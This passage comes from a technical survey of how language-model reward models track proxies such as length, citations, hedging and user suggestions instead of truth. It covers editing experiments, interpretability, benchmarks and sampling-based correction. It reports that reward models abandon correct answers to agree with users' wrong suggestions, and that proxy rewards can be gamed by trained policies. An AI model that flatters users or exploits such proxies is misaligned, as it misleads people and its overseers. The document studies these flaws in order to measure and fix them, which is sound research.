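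Researchers can also edit the user's message. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favoured it between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The table shows three of the five.

| Reward model | Favours user's wrong answer (%) | Favours user's correct answer (%) |
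|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is nearly always correct when the user is right, but when the user is wrong, it abandons its original correct answer more than half the time. The DeBERTa model follows the user about equally often whether the user is right or wrong. It originally chose the correct answer to every one of these questions, yet it was right only 60 percent of the time when given a correct hint, so many of its original choices were probably luck.

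### Regression on existing preferences

Regression needs no new answers because it uses comparisons that people or models have already made. Researchers measure features of each answer and estimate how each feature relates to an answer being preferred, holding the other measured features fixed. The results describe ordinary answers, which edited ones may not resemble. But a feature can seem to affect the preference when the actual cause is something unmeasured that occurs with it.

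The writers in the previous section show how large this effect can be. Their cited answers were true 86 percent of the time and their uncited ones 57 percent. Suppose raters ignore citations, check every date, always choose a true answer over a false one, and flip a coin when both are true or both are false. A cited answer still beats an uncited one about 64 percent of the time, because it is more often true. A regression on citations alone would show a preference for citations, which would disappear if the regression also included the truth of each answer.

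The same difficulty affects one of Fein and colleagues' results. They measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing, compared with that of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. They conclude that reward models reward or punish the styles of specific models. That may be right, but the analysis has no separate measure of quality, and a model whose style earns high rewards might also write better answers.

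### Reading a reward model's internals

The methods above compare inputs with scores. Researchers with access to a reward model's weights can also look at how it computes the score. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, is designed to make this easy. It has 19 heads, each of which predicts one named rating, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or verbosity. A small gating network reads the question and decides how much each head counts:

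R = Σ gᵢ (rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity)

Here rᵢ is the output of head i and gᵢ is its weight. Most heads were highly correlated with verbosity, so the formula subtracts a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity head from each. The multiple is chosen to bring that correlation to zero on a reference dataset.

Each head is named after the rating it learned to predict. The truthfulness head learned from GPT-4's ratings, so a high score means that GPT-4 would probably have called the answer truthful, and GPT-4 was also only judging text. The correctness head learned from human annotators' ratings, which have the same limitation to the extent that the annotators didn't check the facts.

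An informal audit measured how often each head gave the higher score to the response people preferred. A head passed if it did so at least 65 percent of the time with a clear effect. On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses, one of 19 heads passed. On the original RewardBench, 17 passed, and on pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated on five qualities, 18 did. The verbosity head matched 39 percent of the choices in hh-rlhf but 95 percent of those in HelpSteer2 pairs selected to differ mainly in verbosity.

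According to the audit, whether a head seems to match its name depends on the test data. The verbosity result supports this, since 39 percent may only mean that people in the first dataset tended to prefer the shorter response. Disagreement among raters also lowers every score on hh-rlhf. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agree on only about 63 percent of such pairs. If each annotator independently has the same chance of picking the better response, that chance is about 75 percent, so even a perfect scorer would match only about three quarters of the recorded choices.

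But some of the audit's results must belong to heads other than the ones it names. It reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which are on Wang, Xiong and colleagues' list. The model's actual heads include five for rating code. The verbosity finding is probably still right, because a head that measured something unrelated would be unlikely to score 95 percent, but the audit's figures for safety and honesty deserve little trust.

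An exact breakdown of a reward model's score can mislead readers about which components cause it. A reward model's final internal state is a sum of contributions from its components, and the score is a linear function of that state, so *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits the score exactly into one part per component. On one pair of responses, the last few layers of a Skywork reward model contributed most of the difference in score. Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the other one and measured how far the score moved. The earliest layers had by far the largest effects, and the last ones had almost none. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and its effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs per model are very few, but they are enough to show that a component with a large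 contribution need not be an important cause of the score.

Nadaf searched the Skywork model's internal state for directions that corresponded to concepts such as confidence and hedging, then measured how well each aligned with the direction that raises the score. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both aligned positively and almost equally (0.26 and 0.25). The two directions probably share something that neither name describes, so the names may mislead.

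### Mechanistic reward shaping

A stronger test of what a direction does is to remove it and see whether the scores change as expected. Fein and colleagues do this with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping:

1. Run the reward model on pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as hedging, and record its final internal state for each.
2. Subtract the average state for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
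3. For any new answer with internal state h, remove the part that lies along p before computing the score:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

When α is 1, the edit removes the whole component of h along p. If w is the direction that determines the score, the edit changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p), so it has an effect only when w overlaps with p. Suppose a hedged answer has p · h = 3 and the model penalises hedging, with w · p = −0.5. The hedge lowers the answer's score by 1.5 points, and removing the whole component raises the score by the same amount.

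The method reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Afterwards, each model tended to score direct answers higher on questions it got right and hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong, so reducing the penalty evidently revealed some information about the model's reliability. The length edit cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, although Fein and colleagues had built the direction for that edit from school mathematics. With all the edits combined, average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

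Removing a proxy had a much smaller effect on correctness. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, the length edit nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length within each problem but raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

The edit can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers, then measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. Increasing the strength of the edit, α, from 1 to 1.5 eliminated the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Developers need answers of known correctness to find the right value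 of α.

Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to make the models less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestions without also making them less likely to accept right ones, or causing other problems. If a scorer represents "the user said so" and "this is correct" along overlapping directions, removing the first also removes part of the second.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

Training on facts can also give a reward model a preference nobody intended. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then tested them on politics. They used four sources of training data: TruthfulQA, Wikipedia-based claims about people and things (FEVER), science questions (SciQ), and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. For each source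 they trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated this on five splits of the data.

The test used 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, with instructions to keep the two similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements got higher average rewards in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the lean usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

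The political lean varied by topic, so a uniform preference for one side does not explain it. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, the models trained on truthfulness data favoured left-leaning statements about labour unions by 0.23 reward units, but right-leaning statements about the death penalty by 0.15 and about taxation by 0.03.

Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the left lean. The first was that the training data contained political material. They found such material in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other sources, and models trained without it still leaned left. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as fewer negations. A simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for the 4,000 generated statements but not for the other three sources. This rules out simple habits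 of wording as the explanation in those three, though a larger model could pick up subtler ones. They also suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which topics are politicised, but they did not test this.

The study measures how political lean affects the score, as an editing test would. It doesn't show that the reward models prefer falsehoods, because most of the test statements are opinions and nobody labelled any of them true or false. Some left-leaning statements, for instance about climate change, may also contain more factually correct claims. Measuring accuracy on conflict pairs would require factual claims from both sides that someone has checked. Canavan and colleagues later used such claims to test unsupervised labelling, and most of the labels followed politics more closely than fact.

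### What RewardBench 2 measures

Few developers run all these tests, so they often rely on a benchmark score. RewardBench 2 covers six areas, including factuality, which it tests with the 475 questions described in the first section. For these questions, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers as accurate or inaccurate and assembled the answers into sets of four. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set, and discarded the roughly 30 percent of sets on which the two models disagreed.

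Both models had therefore agreed with every remaining label. But when Malik and colleagues tested the same two models on the finished benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the labelled answer 73.3 percent of the time and GPT-4o 56.8 percent. The test prompts differed from the labelling prompts, and tied ratings earned partial credit, which may explain much of the drop from full agreement. The drop still suggests that which answer a language model rates as accurate depends heavily on how one asks.

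A reward model can also score well by matching GPT-4o's judgments. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences. GPT-4o judged the pairs in one of them, Tulu. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model, training on Tulu gave a factuality score of 75.4 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for the other collection. Tulu may contain more information about facts, but the benchmark can't separate this from a tendency to agree with GPT-4o, because both would raise the score.

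A model's overall score is a poor guide to its factuality score. In the 2025 results, GPT-4.1 scored 82.9 percent on factuality and 72.3 percent overall, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.9 percent on factuality and 73.1 percent overall. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 percent overall in *Skill-RM* (2026), the second-highest in that comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database has results for 188 reward models and judges, and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. However, some of the remaining errors on the factuality questions may be in the labels.

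### From a benchmark score to a trained policy

A benchmark is most useful if it predicts what happens when developers use the reward model. RewardBench 2 does this for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality predicted the average better than any other area of the benchmark. But the correlation was relatively low for PopQA, a set of questions about sometimes obscure facts and the most direct test of factual recall among the seven.

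Reward models' scores were much weaker predictors of policy quality in reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, only the lowest scores predicted a poor policy. Models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring models produced worse policies, especially when the reward model and the policy started from different models, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 SFT.

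In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict how people rate a model trained with it. They collected 16,038 human choices between responses, along with 2,555 questions that have checkable answers and 32 responses to each. They then used nine reward models to pick chosen and rejected responses for DPO, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one's picks, and gathered 12,190 public votes on the trained models. Five of the nine were rated above Llama's 1178 before DPO, with the best at 1216. The other four were rated between 1172 and 1176. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had one of the best scores on the original RewardBench.

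Accuracy on the human choices predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave the most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Accuracy on the checkable questions predicted them less well, as one would expect when the ratings come from people's votes, since people can prefer a wrong response.

A baseline in the same study that simply prefers the longer response matched the human choice 59.8 percent of the time on the harder prompts, slightly more often than Nemotron's 59.3 percent. On the checkable questions, it averaged 46 percent, which is below chance. A benchmark that predicts what people will like therefore gives little evidence of whether a policy will be truthful, unless someone checks the policy's answers.

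### Correcting a judge with a small checked sample

People can correct an automatic judge's estimate of how many claims are true by checking a small sample, which avoids the work of checking every claim. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of 10,000 claims from a policy. People then check 400 more claims, drawn at random from the same source, and find that the judge's acceptance rate on them is 8 percentage points higher than the share that is true. The corrected estimate of the share of the policy's claims that are true is 90 − 8 = 82 percent.

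Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a margin of error. Let f be the judge's verdict on a claim (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and y the truth (1 or 0). With N unchecked claims and n checked ones, the estimate and its 95 percent interval are

θ = mean of f over the N claims − mean of (f − y) over the n claims

θ ± 1.96 √(Var(f)/N + Var(f − y)/n)

Suppose the judge accepted 40 false claims among the 400 and rejected 8 true ones. It then counted 32 too many claims as true, an excess of 8 points. The variance of f is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance of f − y is 48/400 − 0.08² ≈ 0.114. The interval is 82 percent plus or minus 3.4 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 checked claims, so having the judge score a million claims would barely narrow the interval.

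Without the judge, the same 400 checks would give 82 percent plus or minus 3.8 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 100 extra checks. A worse judge, wrong about 30 percent of the checked claims and still 8 points too generous, would increase the margin to 5.3 points, and the developers would do better to ignore it. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

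The checked claims must be a random sample of the claims the estimate covers. If the checkers pick famous topics, where judges make fewer mistakes, the correction will be too small. The correction also applies only to the policy that wrote the claims. Training against the judge favours claims that the judge wrongly accepts, so an 8-point correction from before training may be far too small afterwards. Developers therefore need a new sample after training. The checkers must also compare the claims with the world. If they see only retrieved evidence, their labels can correct an estimate of how many claims the evidence supports, but not of how many are true.

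A random sample is also an inefficient way to measure accuracy on conflict pairs. If 20 percent of pairs are conflict pairs, 400 random pairs include only about 80, and an accuracy of 25 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. When developers can detect the proxy automatically, as with citations or length, they can sample extra pairs in which the two answers differ on it and have people check those.

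### Questions that nobody can check

The formula has no term for claims that the checkers can't settle. Suppose they can't settle 20 percent of the claims in a random sample, and 82 percent of the rest are true. The policy's overall rate of true claims is 66 percent if all the unsettled claims are false, and 86 percent if they are all true. Checking more of the easy claims doesn't narrow this range. Dropping the unsettled claims gives a single figure, 82 percent, but it covers only the claims that people can check.

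Most of the evidence in this section comes from questions whose answers could be checked or agreed on. Malik and colleagues removed the factuality questions on which their judges disagreed, Frick and colleagues used questions with known answers, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested verifiable tasks. These choices were reasonable because a test needs labels. But a reward model is most likely to depend on a proxy on the questions they left out, because neither it nor its raters could recall the answer.

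Even when nobody can check the answer to a question, developers can test what changes a reward model's score. They can add a citation to an answer, remove a hedge or double the length, and see how far the score moves, all without knowing the truth. If a citation adds 1.4 points on these questions, that is a reason to distrust high scores on them. But developers can't measure the effect of truth, so they can't tell whether it is larger or smaller than 1.4 points, and they wouldn't notice if the reward model had stopped tracking truth on these questions.

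To apply these measurements to uncheckable questions, researchers have to assume that a scorer treats them like checkable ones. They can partly test this by sorting the checkable questions by difficulty, for example by how long an expert needed to settle each, and plotting accuracy on conflict pairs against it. If accuracy falls from 90 percent on questions that take a minute to 60 percent on those that take a day, it would be unwise to expect 90 percent on questions that no expert has settled. If accuracy stays flat, that is encouraging, but it could still fall on questions that people can't answer.
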